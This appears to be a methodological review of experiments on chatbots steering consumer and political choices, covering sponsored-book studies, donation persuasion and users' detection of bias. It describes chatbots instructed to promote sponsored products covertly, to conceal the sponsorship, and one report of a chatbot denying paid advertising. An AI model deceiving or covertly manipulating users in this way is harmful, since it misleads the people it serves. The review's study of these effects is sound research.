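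Other results suggest that conversation adds even less. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which in-depth conversations with a chatbot seemed to work no better than a single basic argument. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study in Hebrew with 200 participants, found significant changes of opinion regardless of the mode of interaction. But its participants were split across several conditions, so it could easily have missed an advantage of the size found in the larger study.

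Some experiments comparing search and chat include an intermediate condition. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) assigned people to use ordinary web search, a conversational search system, or the same system with references to its sources while researching a controversial topic for a short essay. The third condition lets researchers separate the effect of conversing with the system from the effect of not seeing its sources.

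Another solution is to give both tools the same material. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums or a traditional digital guide. The chatbot improved people's ability to answer in-depth questions and reduced overconfidence. The interface can evidently matter even when the information is much the same, so the small estimate for Chat–Placement doesn't necessarily apply to chatbots in general.

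### How strong is the search benchmark?

In Search–Placement, top position barely raised sponsored choices above chance, to 22.4%. If some people always took the first option and everyone else ignored the order, the first group would need to be only 3% of people to produce that rate, and about 8% to produce 26.5%, the upper end of the interval. For Chat–Placement, the best estimate of the first group's share is 8.5%.

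These results don't show that paid placement hardly works, because advertisers buy more than the experiment's search arm provided. Search advertising brought in $84 billion in 2022, more than any other form of internet advertising, according to industry figures cited in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), though spending on that scale doesn't prove that the advertisements work, let alone how well.

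In the experiment's search arm, a sponsored book moved up within a single page of ten, where a patient shopper would have seen it anyway. A real advertiser can pay to lift a product from the seventh page, where almost nobody would have found it. Advertisers also write their own copy and choose which searches to appear in, while the sponsored books kept the same neutral text as the other books. However, real search advertisements usually carry a label, and not having one ought to have helped the sponsored books.

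The task may have weakened the effect of being listed first. Participants had come to choose one book, they expected to receive it, and they had nothing else to do on the site. Someone buying printer paper in a hurry may well click on the first result.

The size of the chatbot's lead depends on what it is compared with. If paid placement in a real shop drew 35% of choices and the chatbot still drew 61.2%, the lead would be 26 pp, and the chatbot would not quite double sponsored choices, let alone triple them. The experiment compares a chatbot instructed to sell with a search page that does little to promote sponsored products. The 34.4 pp difference from Chat–Placement has a similar weakness, since that chatbot isn't instructed to sell. It is the right comparison for measuring the effect of the sales instructions, but it can't show how much better a seller would do with a chatbot than with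 good conventional advertising.

### When the answer is wrong

Microsoft researchers had compared the two kinds of tool for consumer decisions three years earlier, without any sponsor. In the first experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, participants imagined running a delivery service in a city and chose between two SUVs. The better car was the one with more cargo space relative to its length, so every choice had a correct answer. One group used a search engine built on Bing. The other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences. The researchers deliberately prevented it from referring back to earlier questions, to keep it as close as possible to the search engine.

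People took 1.6 minutes per decision with the tool and 3.4 minutes with the search engine. They sent fewer queries with the tool (1.9 against 2.5), but included more in each one. On the four routine pairs, they chose correctly about 95% of the time with the tool and 92% with the search engine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The fifth pair was chosen to mislead people using the language model. It included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, making the roomiest car look like the smallest. Accuracy was 93% in the search group and 47% in the group with the language model.

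Of the 51 people who used the model, 30 sent a single query. The model gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. Many of these 23 had pasted in the task instructions. The other seven got the right answer and chose the right car. The eleven people who sent four or more queries all chose correctly. Nobody who saw the implausibly small figure asked about it again. Model users and search engine users rated the reliability of their results about equally, but model users enjoyed the experience much more (4.41 against 3.10 out of 5).

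The gap of 46 percentage points shows how people behave once an error occurs. It doesn't estimate how often people go wrong with chatbots, because the researchers chose the car for its tendency to produce an error. Participants also earned $4 whether they were right or wrong, so they had little reason to check.

The search group's result also calls for some caution. The published estimates match 27 correct answers out of 29, which means the group was much smaller than the other group of 51. If everyone had an even chance of getting either tool, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Perhaps some less diligent people gave up on the slower search task, which could have inflated the group's accuracy, although it could hardly explain an accuracy gap this large.

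GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and a current model that can look things up might well get the 4Runner right. The result is still useful because it matches the book experiment. In both, replacing the search engine with a language model made little difference to people's choices as long as the model had no particular slant. Many people followed the tool when it gave a wrong answer, and many also followed the chatbot that was pushing a book. A search page shows several sources that can disagree, but a user who gets a single written answer has to look for a second opinion.

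A follow-up experiment with 120 people compared different versions of the language model tool and had no search group. On the difficult pair, 26% chose correctly when the answer appeared as plain text. Accuracy rose to 53% when the tool marked doubtful figures in red, and to 58% when it also marked reliable ones in green. More people also sent another query when figures were marked. The red marking warned about specific numbers, so people could see exactly what to check.

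### Learning political facts

Later trials have mostly compared search and chat on political knowledge. The largest covered here comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 UK residents research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19). Participants used an internet search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). Before and after their research, they rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics. The two topics that a person didn't research served as a control.

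Doing research improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by an estimated 0.26 in the units of the statistical model. Using a chatbot instead of search had an estimated additional effect of 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

The phrase "as effectively" in the title is stronger than this result supports. Luettgau and colleagues had defined a zone of effects too small to matter, and they count it as support that the interval encloses this whole zone. But to show equivalence, the whole interval would have to lie inside the zone. Given this interval, a chatbot could improve knowledge by up to 50% more than search does, or by about a third less. Large differences are unlikely, but moderate ones are still possible.

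In a second trial, with 1,711 people, researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side of the issue or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed what people learned, compared with GPT-4o under its standard instructions. This seems to contradict the book experiment, but if a model argues for a claim with half of the people and against it with the other half, the two effects can cancel out in an average that ignores direction. That makes the result weaker evidence against persuasion. Measuring how far people moved toward the side the model argued for would avoid this problem. The book experiment avoids it by counting how often people chose whichever book the model was promoting.

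A near-zero difference between two tools could also mean that neither works. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, included a group with no resources to check for this. In two nationally representative experiments, on US crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT learned more than that group and about as much as people who used Google. ChatGPT users did, however, understand the material better than those who used Google.

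Search engines are also becoming a less stable basis for comparison. Luettgau and colleagues note that most now include features such as AI-written summaries. A trial that uses a commercial search engine today may therefore be comparing one language model with another. They also note that the chatbots in their own trial were not the newest, search-enabled kind. The search page in the book experiment had no AI summary.

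### The same writer under two names

Participants who move from a search page to a chatbot also change their idea of who is advising them. None of the missing arms would isolate the effect of that change, because anyone using the chatbot knows it is a chatbot. Testing it requires keeping the writer the same and changing the label.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

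Tomaino explains this by what people believe about AI. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. They therefore saw little point in arguing with it. People who argue come up with reasons for their own view, which strengthens it, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. Three further tests fit this account. The advantage of the AI label shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer.

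The researchers control only the label, but the conversations don't stay identical. If people argue more with a supposed human, the model has more objections to answer and will write different replies. The experiment measures the total effect of the label, including those changes.

Not every study finds such an effect. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories and other questionable ideas whether people saw their partner as a machine or a person. Conspiracy theories are a very different subject from exercise times, and someone who has followed a conspiracy theory for years may have arguments ready for either kind of partner. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes another study, in which people who believed they were debating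 an AI were more likely to shift their opinions. But those participants were guessing who their opponent was, and the change of opinion could have caused the guess, because someone who has just lost an argument may find it easier to believe that a machine won it.

If Tomaino is right about the mechanism, that mechanism probably contributed little to the 61.2%. Shoppers who ask for a thriller have no position to defend, and much of the model's persuasion was in the book descriptions, which are closer to a one-way message than to a debate. A bookshop experiment could check this by showing all shoppers the same persuasive descriptions, attributed to an AI assistant, the shop's staff or the publisher. The publisher's label might well make the largest difference, since people know that publishers want to sell their books.

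## How do experiments measure whether people would buy?

Participants in the book experiment got their book for free, so choosing it isn't the same as buying it. A shopper has to pay, and can also leave without buying anything. Researchers measure whether people would buy in several ways, which differ mainly in what a participant loses by giving an insincere answer.

| Measure | What the participant does | What an insincere answer costs her |
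|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Says whether she would buy or use the product | Nothing |
| Hypothetical choice | Picks one of several products but won't receive it | Nothing |
| Choice of a product to receive | Picks a product and expects to get it | The product she would have preferred |
| Product or cash | Keeps the product or takes money instead | Whichever of the two she wanted more |
| Spending or donating | Hands over real money | The money |

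Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to make a hypothetical choice, picking an SUV for a delivery service they imagined running. The persuasion rate is based on which product people choose to receive, and the sales rate on whether they choose the product or cash. Amit Zac and Michal Gal measured how much people spent when a chatbot advised them. Researchers can also count actual purchases on retail sites.

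### What people say they will do

People tend to say they would buy more than they actually buy when they have to pay. Researchers call this hypothetical bias. Someone answering a hypothetical question doesn't need to think about what else the money could buy.

The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows a gap between what people said they would do and what they chose, although it wasn't set up to test this. Before the cash offer, participants rated how likely they were to read their book within a month, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was between 4.2 and 4.4 in every arm. Then 64% gave up the book for a dollar. Even if everyone who kept the book had answered 5, those who took the dollar would have averaged about 3.9, close to "likely". Some of them may have planned to borrow the book instead, but that can hardly explain most of the gap.

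Hypothetical bias doesn't always spoil a comparison between arms. Suppose that in every arm, only half of the people who say they would buy really would. The measured share of buyers in each arm is then twice as high as it should be, and so is the difference between arms in percentage points, but the ratio between arms is still right. Both the ratio and the difference are misleading if the treatment changes how people answer as well as what they want, for instance because cheerful text makes them more agreeable.

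One study of product reviews measured only whether people said they would buy. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a language model's summary of a review than after reading the review. According to UC San Diego's news page, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals.

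The gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%, so the headline's figure of 32% understates the result if readers take it literally.

The bigger problem is that the researchers picked reviews whose tone the model had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive, so many people in the summary group were probably reading praise for a product that the reviewer had disliked. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), four models each summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and only 1.4 to 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. If those summaries raise stated purchases by 32 pp and all the others have no effect, the average effect of a summary is between 0.4 and 0.7 pp.

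Other changes of tone were more common, but they didn't mostly favour the product. The most frequent change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6 to 7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for the fourth. Overall, the three models made reviews more positive about as often as more negative, while the fourth made them more negative twice as often as more positive. The models are also small or old, such as GPT-3.5 and Phi-3-mini. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can mislead people, but not that summaries generally make people more likely to buy.

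The 52% also looks high. If most of the original reviews were negative, people who had just read a bad review still said they would buy the product about half the time. People spending their own money would probably have been more careful.

### A book or a dollar

In the book experiment, a participant keeps her book if she values it more than the $1 on offer. The sales rate is therefore the share of participants who value the book at more than $1, and persuasion changes it only when it moves someone's valuation above or below $1. If a sales pitch raises a participant's valuation from 20 cents to 80 cents, she still takes the dollar.

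The size of the offer matters for the same reason. When Salvi and colleagues offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the cash, so the main experiment could hardly have detected any difference between arms with that offer. At $1, about 35% kept the book, which left room for the rate to rise or fall.

Responses to the two offers suggest that the books were worth less than $1 to about two thirds of participants, between $1 and $2 to most of the others, and more than $2 to hardly anyone. The average Kindle price in the catalogue was $7.40, and the cheapest book cost $2.99. The sales rate therefore doesn't estimate how many people would have bought the book in a shop, where sales might have been close to zero.

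Participants could have preferred the dollar even if the books were good. They had come to Prolific to earn money, and a dollar increased their $2 payment by half. They could also expect to wait up to a month for the book, and frequent readers may already own several books they haven't started.

The stakes were low, which also affects how to read the persuasion rate. Even in Search–Placement, where nobody argued for any book, 67% preferred the dollar to the book they had picked. That book was worth less than $1 to them, so they could lose less than $1 by ending up with a different one. The 61.2% in Chat–Persuasion shows what people choose when they lose little by giving in to the chatbot. They might resist much more if they were choosing a laptop.

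Researchers would learn more from a series of offers than from a single one. They could ask each participant to choose between the book and 25 cents, 50 cents, $1, $2 and so on, then pick one of these choices at random and carry it out. Since any choice might count, participants would have a reason to answer each one honestly. Their answers would show roughly how much each person values the book, so researchers could detect a pitch that raised that value from 20 cents to 80 cents.

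Salvi and colleagues predicted that both chatbot arms in their first study would have higher sales rates than search, but the results did not support this. The rate was 33.1% in Search–Placement, 30.3% in Chat–Placement and 37.6% in Chat–Persuasion. In the second study, it was 38.7% with labels and 38.2% with subtle persuasion. None of the ten differences between arms was significant after correction. People enjoyed the chatbot more than the search engine, but there is no clear sign that it led them to books they valued more.

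The researchers argue convincingly that it was harmless that they ended up paying participants the retail price instead of delivering the eBooks, since nobody knew during the experiment. If participants had known, they would have been choosing between $1 and at least $2.99, and almost all would have "kept the book". Rumours are also unlikely to have been a problem, because the February study ended less than a month after the January study began, so no book was overdue yet. Any harm would be to later experiments, because participants who expect cash instead of the promised product have a reason to pick the most expensive one.

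### Do equal sales rates show conviction?

Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot "generated genuine conviction". They reason that people who had only given in to its sales talk would have dropped the book when offered cash, but people in the chatbot's arm kept it about as often as those in the other arms.

The experiment doesn't establish that people bought about as often with the persuasive chatbot as with search, or that the chatbot raised sales by a useful amount. The sales rate was 4.6 pp higher in Chat–Persuasion than in Search–Placement, with an interval of −4.7 to 13.8 pp after correction for ten comparisons. The chatbot could therefore have led to about 5 fewer buyers per 100 people, or 14 more. Fourteen more would be an increase of about 40% over search, which would be valuable to a shop.

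To show that two rates are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test, with a margin fixed in advance for differences too small to matter. Suppose the margin is 5 pp. They test two hypotheses: that the true difference is −5 pp or lower, and that it is +5 pp or higher. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the rates are equivalent within 5 pp. This amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. (It is a 90% interval because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.)

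The difference of 4.6 pp has a standard error of 3.4 pp. Without the correction for ten comparisons, its 90% interval runs from −1.0 to 10.2 pp, so the two arms fail the equivalence test. They would pass only with a margin of more than 10 pp, which is nearly a third of the sales rate in the search arm. The book experiment had about 400 people per arm, but even if the true rates were identical, researchers would need almost 1,600 per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 pp.

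The argument about conviction requires only that the sales rate not fall, and the lower end of the interval makes a fall of more than 5 pp unlikely. Persuasion may even have raised the rate. Across the three persuasion arms, 461 of 1,207 people kept their book (38.2%), compared with 255 of 805 in the two placement arms (31.7%). This difference of 6.5 pp is about three standard errors. But the researchers didn't register this comparison, and it mixes the January and February participants, so a new experiment would have to confirm it.

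A more serious difficulty is that the published sales rates combine people who chose a sponsored book with people who didn't. The claim about conviction concerns only the first group. In Chat–Persuasion, 247 people chose a sponsored book, 157 chose another one, and 152 of the 404 kept what they had chosen. All three of these invented cases fit those totals:

| Invented case | Keep a sponsored book | Keep another book | Keep any book |
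|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored books are less valued | 74 of 247 (30%) | 78 of 157 (50%) | 152 of 404 (38%) |
| No difference | 93 of 247 (38%) | 59 of 157 (38%) | 152 of 404 (38%) |
| Sponsored books are more valued | 111 of 247 (45%) | 41 of 157 (26%) | 152 of 404 (38%) |

In the top row, many people give in to the chatbot and then readily swap the book for a dollar, which the equal sales rates are supposed to rule out.

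Reporting the two groups separately would help but wouldn't be conclusive, because participants' own choices determine which group they are in. People who know what they want are probably more likely both to resist the chatbot and to keep their book. Sponsored books could then have a lower keep rate even if the chatbot didn't change how much anyone valued them.

One way to avoid this problem is to count the people who both choose a sponsored book and keep it, as a share of everyone in the arm. That share would be 18%, 23% or 27% in the three cases. Because it includes all participants, random assignment makes it comparable between arms. It is also closer to what a sponsor would pay for. If people in the search arm kept sponsored and other books equally often, the share there would be about 7%, well below the persuasive chatbot's share in all three cases.

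Even equal keep rates in both groups wouldn't prove that the chatbot had convinced people of a book's value. If a participant likes several of the books about equally, the chatbot can move her from one to another without changing how much she values the one she ends up with, and she will be just as likely to keep it. The survey responses also showed no sign of extra conviction. People's confidence that the book suited them averaged 3.79 out of 5 in Chat–Persuasion and 3.85 in Search–Placement, a difference well within chance.

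The sales rates are good evidence that persuasion didn't leave many people with books they considered worthless. This is a weaker claim than "genuine conviction", because it is equally consistent with a chatbot that made people enthusiastic about a book and one that only swayed their choice between books they valued about equally.

### Choosing again after the debriefing

When the researchers had revealed the purpose of the study and the sponsored books, they repeated the offer. They had predicted that people would stick to their decisions. This is what happened:

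| Arm | Kept the book at first | Changed from book to cash | Changed from cash to book | Kept the book in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search–Placement | 133 | 10 | 5 | 128 |
| Chat–Placement | 122 | 14 | 1 | 109 |
| Chat–Persuasion | 152 | 26 | 5 | 131 |
| Chat–Persuasion Explicit | 155 | 23 | 3 | 135 |
| Chat–Persuasion Subtle | 154 | 24 | 3 | 133 |

In the Chat–Persuasion arm, the sales rate fell by 5.2 percentage points, from 37.6% to 32.4%. Salvi and colleagues call such changes modest. But this is a net change across all 404 participants, most of whom had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the 152 people who had kept their book, 26 (17%) gave it up, while five people switched from the dollar to the book. In the search arm, 10 of 133 (about 8%) gave up their book. Most people stood by their decision, but about one in six is not a trivial share when the message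 changed nothing about the book.

The paper contrasts the chat arms, where the fall was always significant, with the search arm, where it wasn't. Comparing the sizes of the falls directly gives stronger evidence. The fall was 4.0 pp larger in Chat–Persuasion than in search (standard error 1.7 pp), which is unlikely to be chance if this is the only comparison. In Chat–Placement it was only 2.0 pp larger (standard error about 1.4 pp), which could easily be chance.

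One possible reason for the changes is regret: people learned that the praise for their book was advertising and decided the book was worth less than they had thought. If so, those who changed their minds should mostly be people who had chosen a sponsored book. The paper doesn't report whether they were, but a rough calculation suggests that regret isn't the whole explanation. In Chat–Placement, only 27% of people had chosen a sponsored book. If they kept their books as often as others did, they made up about 33 of the 122 keepers. Since 14 people changed to cash, more than 40% of the keepers with sponsored books must have changed if nobody else did. The same calculation gives about 33% for search and 28% for Chat–Persuasion. Regret would then have been weakest in Chat–Persuasion, where the chatbot promoted books hardest, which makes little sense. Some people therefore probably gave up books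 that weren't sponsored.

Salvi and colleagues favour another explanation, reactance, which is the urge to resist when people feel someone is trying to control them. An annoyed participant may reject anything from the chatbot, sponsored or not. That fits the results from Chat–Placement and from the arm with labels, where people had already known about the promotion but still changed their minds about as often as the others. The researchers suggest that the debriefing affected these people because it presented the study as one of manipulation by AI, which is more alarming than a "Sponsored" label.

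But the same fact also suggests a demand effect, meaning that some people may have switched to cash simply to do what the researchers seemed to want. Telling people that an AI has manipulated them and then immediately repeating a question clearly hints that they should change their answer. The second choice determined the bonus, so complying could cost people something, but someone who valued the book at $1.05 would have lost only 5 cents. The paper reprints the survey questions and the chatbots' instructions but not the debriefing, so readers can't judge how strong the hint was.

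Finally, some people who were nearly indifferent between the cash and the book may have answered differently the second time for no particular reason. A few people switched from cash to the book, which suggests that this happened, but not often.

The existing data can't separate reactance from compliance, but an experiment could by varying what people hear before the second offer. One group would get the offer again with no explanation, which would show how often people change their minds anyway. Another would learn only whether their own book had been sponsored, in neutral words. A third would get the full account of manipulation. If the second group changed no more often than the first, then learning about sponsorship would not be what changes people's choices. To measure compliance, the researchers could also have a computer record the second choice anonymously and tell participants so.

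### Giving money away

Donations avoid some of the problems of the book-or-dollar choice, because the participant gets nothing in return and can give any amount. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used donations to compare a language model with professional fundraisers. The fundraisers were 18 canvassers recruited from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

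Participants chatted by text, usually for about ten minutes, and were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject. Everyone could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The analysis covers 2,888 people: 1,528 who talked to the persuasive AI, 1,019 who talked to a canvasser and 341 in the control group.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6% of the bonus, or about 7 pence per person. The AI raised it by 21.3%, or about 21 pence. The difference is 14.7 percentage points (interval 11.3 to 18.1), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

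Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this as "more than 3x more effective". That ratio compares the increases over the control group, not the total amounts given, and it is much less certain than the difference. The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pp, so if the AI's lead is 14.7 pp, the ratio could be anything from a little over 2 to about 11. The canvassers also had to work in an unfamiliar way, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied. The experiment doesn't show how they would have done face to face.

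Because people could choose the amount, the experiment measured both whether they gave and how much. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and among those who gave, the average donation was 12.9 pence higher. A yes-or-no measure would have missed the difference in amount, much as the sales rate misses an increase in how much someone values a book if that value stays below a dollar. The 12.9 pence difference compares only donors, so it may partly reflect who gave, since the AI may have persuaded different kinds of people than the canvassers did.

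A demand effect could have inflated both increases over the control group, because someone who has just spent ten minutes hearing about a charity can guess what the study is about. This matters less when comparing the AI with the canvassers, since both asked for the same thing. Participants who wanted to please anyone also had to give up real money, although it came from a bonus and not their own savings.

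The experiment also lets researchers compare what people say with what they do. In a separate study by the same team, canvassers from a UK fundraising firm tried to change people's views on policy. They moved attitudes by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale relative to the control group, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. AI's effect was therefore nearly twice that of humans on attitudes, and about three times as large on donations. But AI's lead on both measures doesn't mean that researchers can use attitudes as a substitute for behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier work in which AI's effects on the two were uncorrelated, and in which conversations with a lot of information did less to get people to act, so they gave the model a different strategy for raising donations.

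In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers invited the participants back and gave them another £1. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations this time, and the difference between them was 1.4 percentage points, with an interval of −2.2 to 5.0. This result is disappointing for a charity seeking regular donors, but it would matter much less to a shop that only needs a customer to buy once.

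## Do people notice the steering, and does knowing about it protect them?

In the Chat–Persuasion arm, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, but only 22.3% said they had noticed any bias. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's influence operated "largely below the threshold of consumer awareness". That is probably true of many participants, but the 22.3% figure also depends on how the researchers asked about bias, what people were willing to call bias, and how many would report bias in a shop that has none.

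### Two questions, one score

The survey's first question about bias was, "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" (People who had used the search page saw "search interface" instead.) The bias detection rate is the share of people who answered yes. Those people then marked the books they thought were favoured, and each person's score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. The bias detection accuracy is the average score across the whole arm.

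In Chat–Persuasion, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they marked were sponsored. The average is therefore 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179, or 17.9%.

| Arm | Bias detection rate | Sponsored share of the books marked, among those who reported bias | Bias detection accuracy | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search–Placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | 22.4% |
| Chat–Placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | 26.8% |
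| Chat–Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 61.2% |
| Chat–Persuasion Explicit | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | 55.5% |
| Chat–Persuasion Subtle | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | 40.7% |

In some rows the product differs slightly from the published score (4.0% instead of 3.6% for Chat–Placement) because the researchers weight the five models equally in every figure, while the people who reported bias were not spread evenly across the models.

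In the three persuasion arms, people who reported bias usually marked the right books. The scores are low because most people reported no bias. But in the search arm, the 47 people who reported bias did hardly better than random marking, which would be right 20% of the time.

The score doesn't account for sponsored books that a person fails to mark. Suppose someone refines her request twice and sees 15 books, three of them sponsored. She scores 100% if she marks one sponsored book and nothing else, but only 50% if she marks all three along with three unsponsored books. Also measuring the share of sponsored books that people found would show whether they had spotted the pattern of one promoted book in every row or only noticed one clumsy description.

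Random marking is also too easy a standard for the 80.1%, because people who are unsure don't mark books at random. Someone with a vague suspicion might mark the book they chose. If those who reported bias chose sponsored books as often as everyone else, marking the chosen book would be right 61% of the time in Chat–Persuasion and 22% of the time in the search arm. The 95% interval for the 80.1% runs from 72.6 to 87.5%, above both figures, so many of these people must have noticed something more specific. Marking the first book in a row is always right, which may explain why people in Chat–Placement did better than random marking even though all the books had neutral descriptions.

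The published figures also give a minimum for how many people the chatbot influenced without their reporting it. In Chat–Persuasion, the promotion won over at least 41.2% of participants, the amount by which promoted choices exceeded chance. Even if everyone who reported bias was in this group, at least 18.9% of all participants were won over without reporting it. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 6% for the Subtle arm and zero for the Explicit arm, where the share who reported bias was larger than the minimum share won over.

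### How many people would report bias anyway?

Every arm contained some promotion, so the experiment can't show how often people report bias when there is none. The search arm suggests this isn't rare, since about one in nine people there reported a bias and most of them failed to locate it. They may have meant something other than sponsorship. For instance, the catalogue came from two lists of readers' favourites, so someone who asked for an obscure title and got five bestsellers could reasonably call the results biased.

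Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they say yes. A yes is a hit if there is something to notice and a false alarm if there isn't. The theory assumes that people's suspicion varies along a bell curve, and that real steering moves the whole curve towards greater suspicion. People say yes when their suspicion exceeds a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

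d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left. If people can't tell the situations apart, the two rates are equal and d′ is zero.

The closest thing to a false alarm rate for Chat–Persuasion is the 10.7% of people in Chat–Placement who reported bias. With that figure,

d′ = *z*(0.223) − *z*(0.107) = −0.76 − (−1.24) = 0.48.

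The d′ of 0.48 has a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.69. It means that if two people each used a different chatbot, and we guessed that the more suspicious person had used the persuasive one, we would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The d′ is 0.99 for the Explicit arm (76% right) and 0.19 for the Subtle arm (55% right).

These figures are only illustrative. Chat–Placement also put the sponsored book first, and some of the people who reported bias there may have noticed that. If 5% of people would report bias in a shop without any promotion, d′ for Chat–Persuasion would be 0.88, and at 2% it would be 1.29. People also differ in how suspicious they must be before they report bias, which makes d′ lower for the whole group than for a typical person.

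The calculation shows how much a detection rate depends on people's readiness to say yes. Participants in the book experiment were reluctant to say yes, with or without the sales talk. If they had set their threshold halfway between the two curves, their detection rate would have been about 60% instead of 22%, with about 40% false alarms, even though their ability to detect the steering (d′ = 0.48) was the same.

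An extra arm would measure the missing false alarm rate. In this arm, the software would still draw a "sponsored" book, but the chatbot would describe it like the others and the page would show it in a random position.

### Why did an earlier experiment find 61%?

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher detection rate. In January 2024, 528 people in the UK discussed two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. After up to ten minutes, they said which one they would buy, though nobody received a book. The assistant's system prompt contained instructions to steer customers subtly, and without inventing facts, towards *Norwegian Wood* in one arm and *Kafka on the Shore* in the other.

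Afterwards, 61% of participants said they felt the assistant had tried to steer them towards a particular book, and 96.3% of those participants named the right one. The "without detection" in the title therefore applies only to the other 39%.

These participants had more reason to say yes than those in the book experiment. The instructions stated that the assistant represented a seller who wanted to sell some books more than others. Participants could also earn a £2 bonus for correct answers about the steering, although only one in ten received any bonuses. The steering was also easier to spot, because the whole conversation concerned two books, and the assistant mentioned the one it was promoting about 15 times and the other about 9 times. The experiments differ in so many ways that the gap between 61% and 22% doesn't show that newer models are better at hiding the steering.

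The chatbot steered everyone in this experiment too, so everyone who said yes was correct and the false alarm rate is again unknown. The researchers argue that they didn't need a neutral arm, because its result would fall between those of the two steered arms. That is reasonable for book choices but not for detection. Still, the high share who named the right book is reassuring. Guessers would be right half the time, so roughly 93% of those who said yes must have had some evidence.

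Werner and colleagues also use a different scoring rule for people who noticed nothing. They treat these people as if they had guessed the direction and count half of them as correct, which gives a total of 78.4%. Counting none of them as correct, as in the book experiment, would give 59%. Applying Werner and colleagues' rule to Chat–Persuasion, where a guess is right one time in five, would raise its score from 17.9% to about 33%. The search arm would score 20.5%, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The gap between the two experiments remains large, but the scoring rules explain part of the difference between 78.4% and 17.9%.

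### Seeing a product and recognising an advertisement

People can notice something without seeing it as promotion. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 179 people in the United States, who used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter and believed the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group got ordinary answers, a second got answers with products worked into them, and a third got the same kind of product placement with a small "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of the answer. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5, so each combination had only about 30 people.

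Depending on the combination, between 67 and 88% of people who received advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant wrote, "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored". Some thought the links were references. People rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with hidden advertisements than with none, but the groups were small, so the difference may be due to chance.

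About half of the people in the labelled groups overlooked the "Sponsored" link, and only four clicked it. Roughly 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising instead, and one of them complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Asking would not have helped in the book experiment's Chat–Persuasion arm either, because the model was instructed not to reveal the sponsorship.

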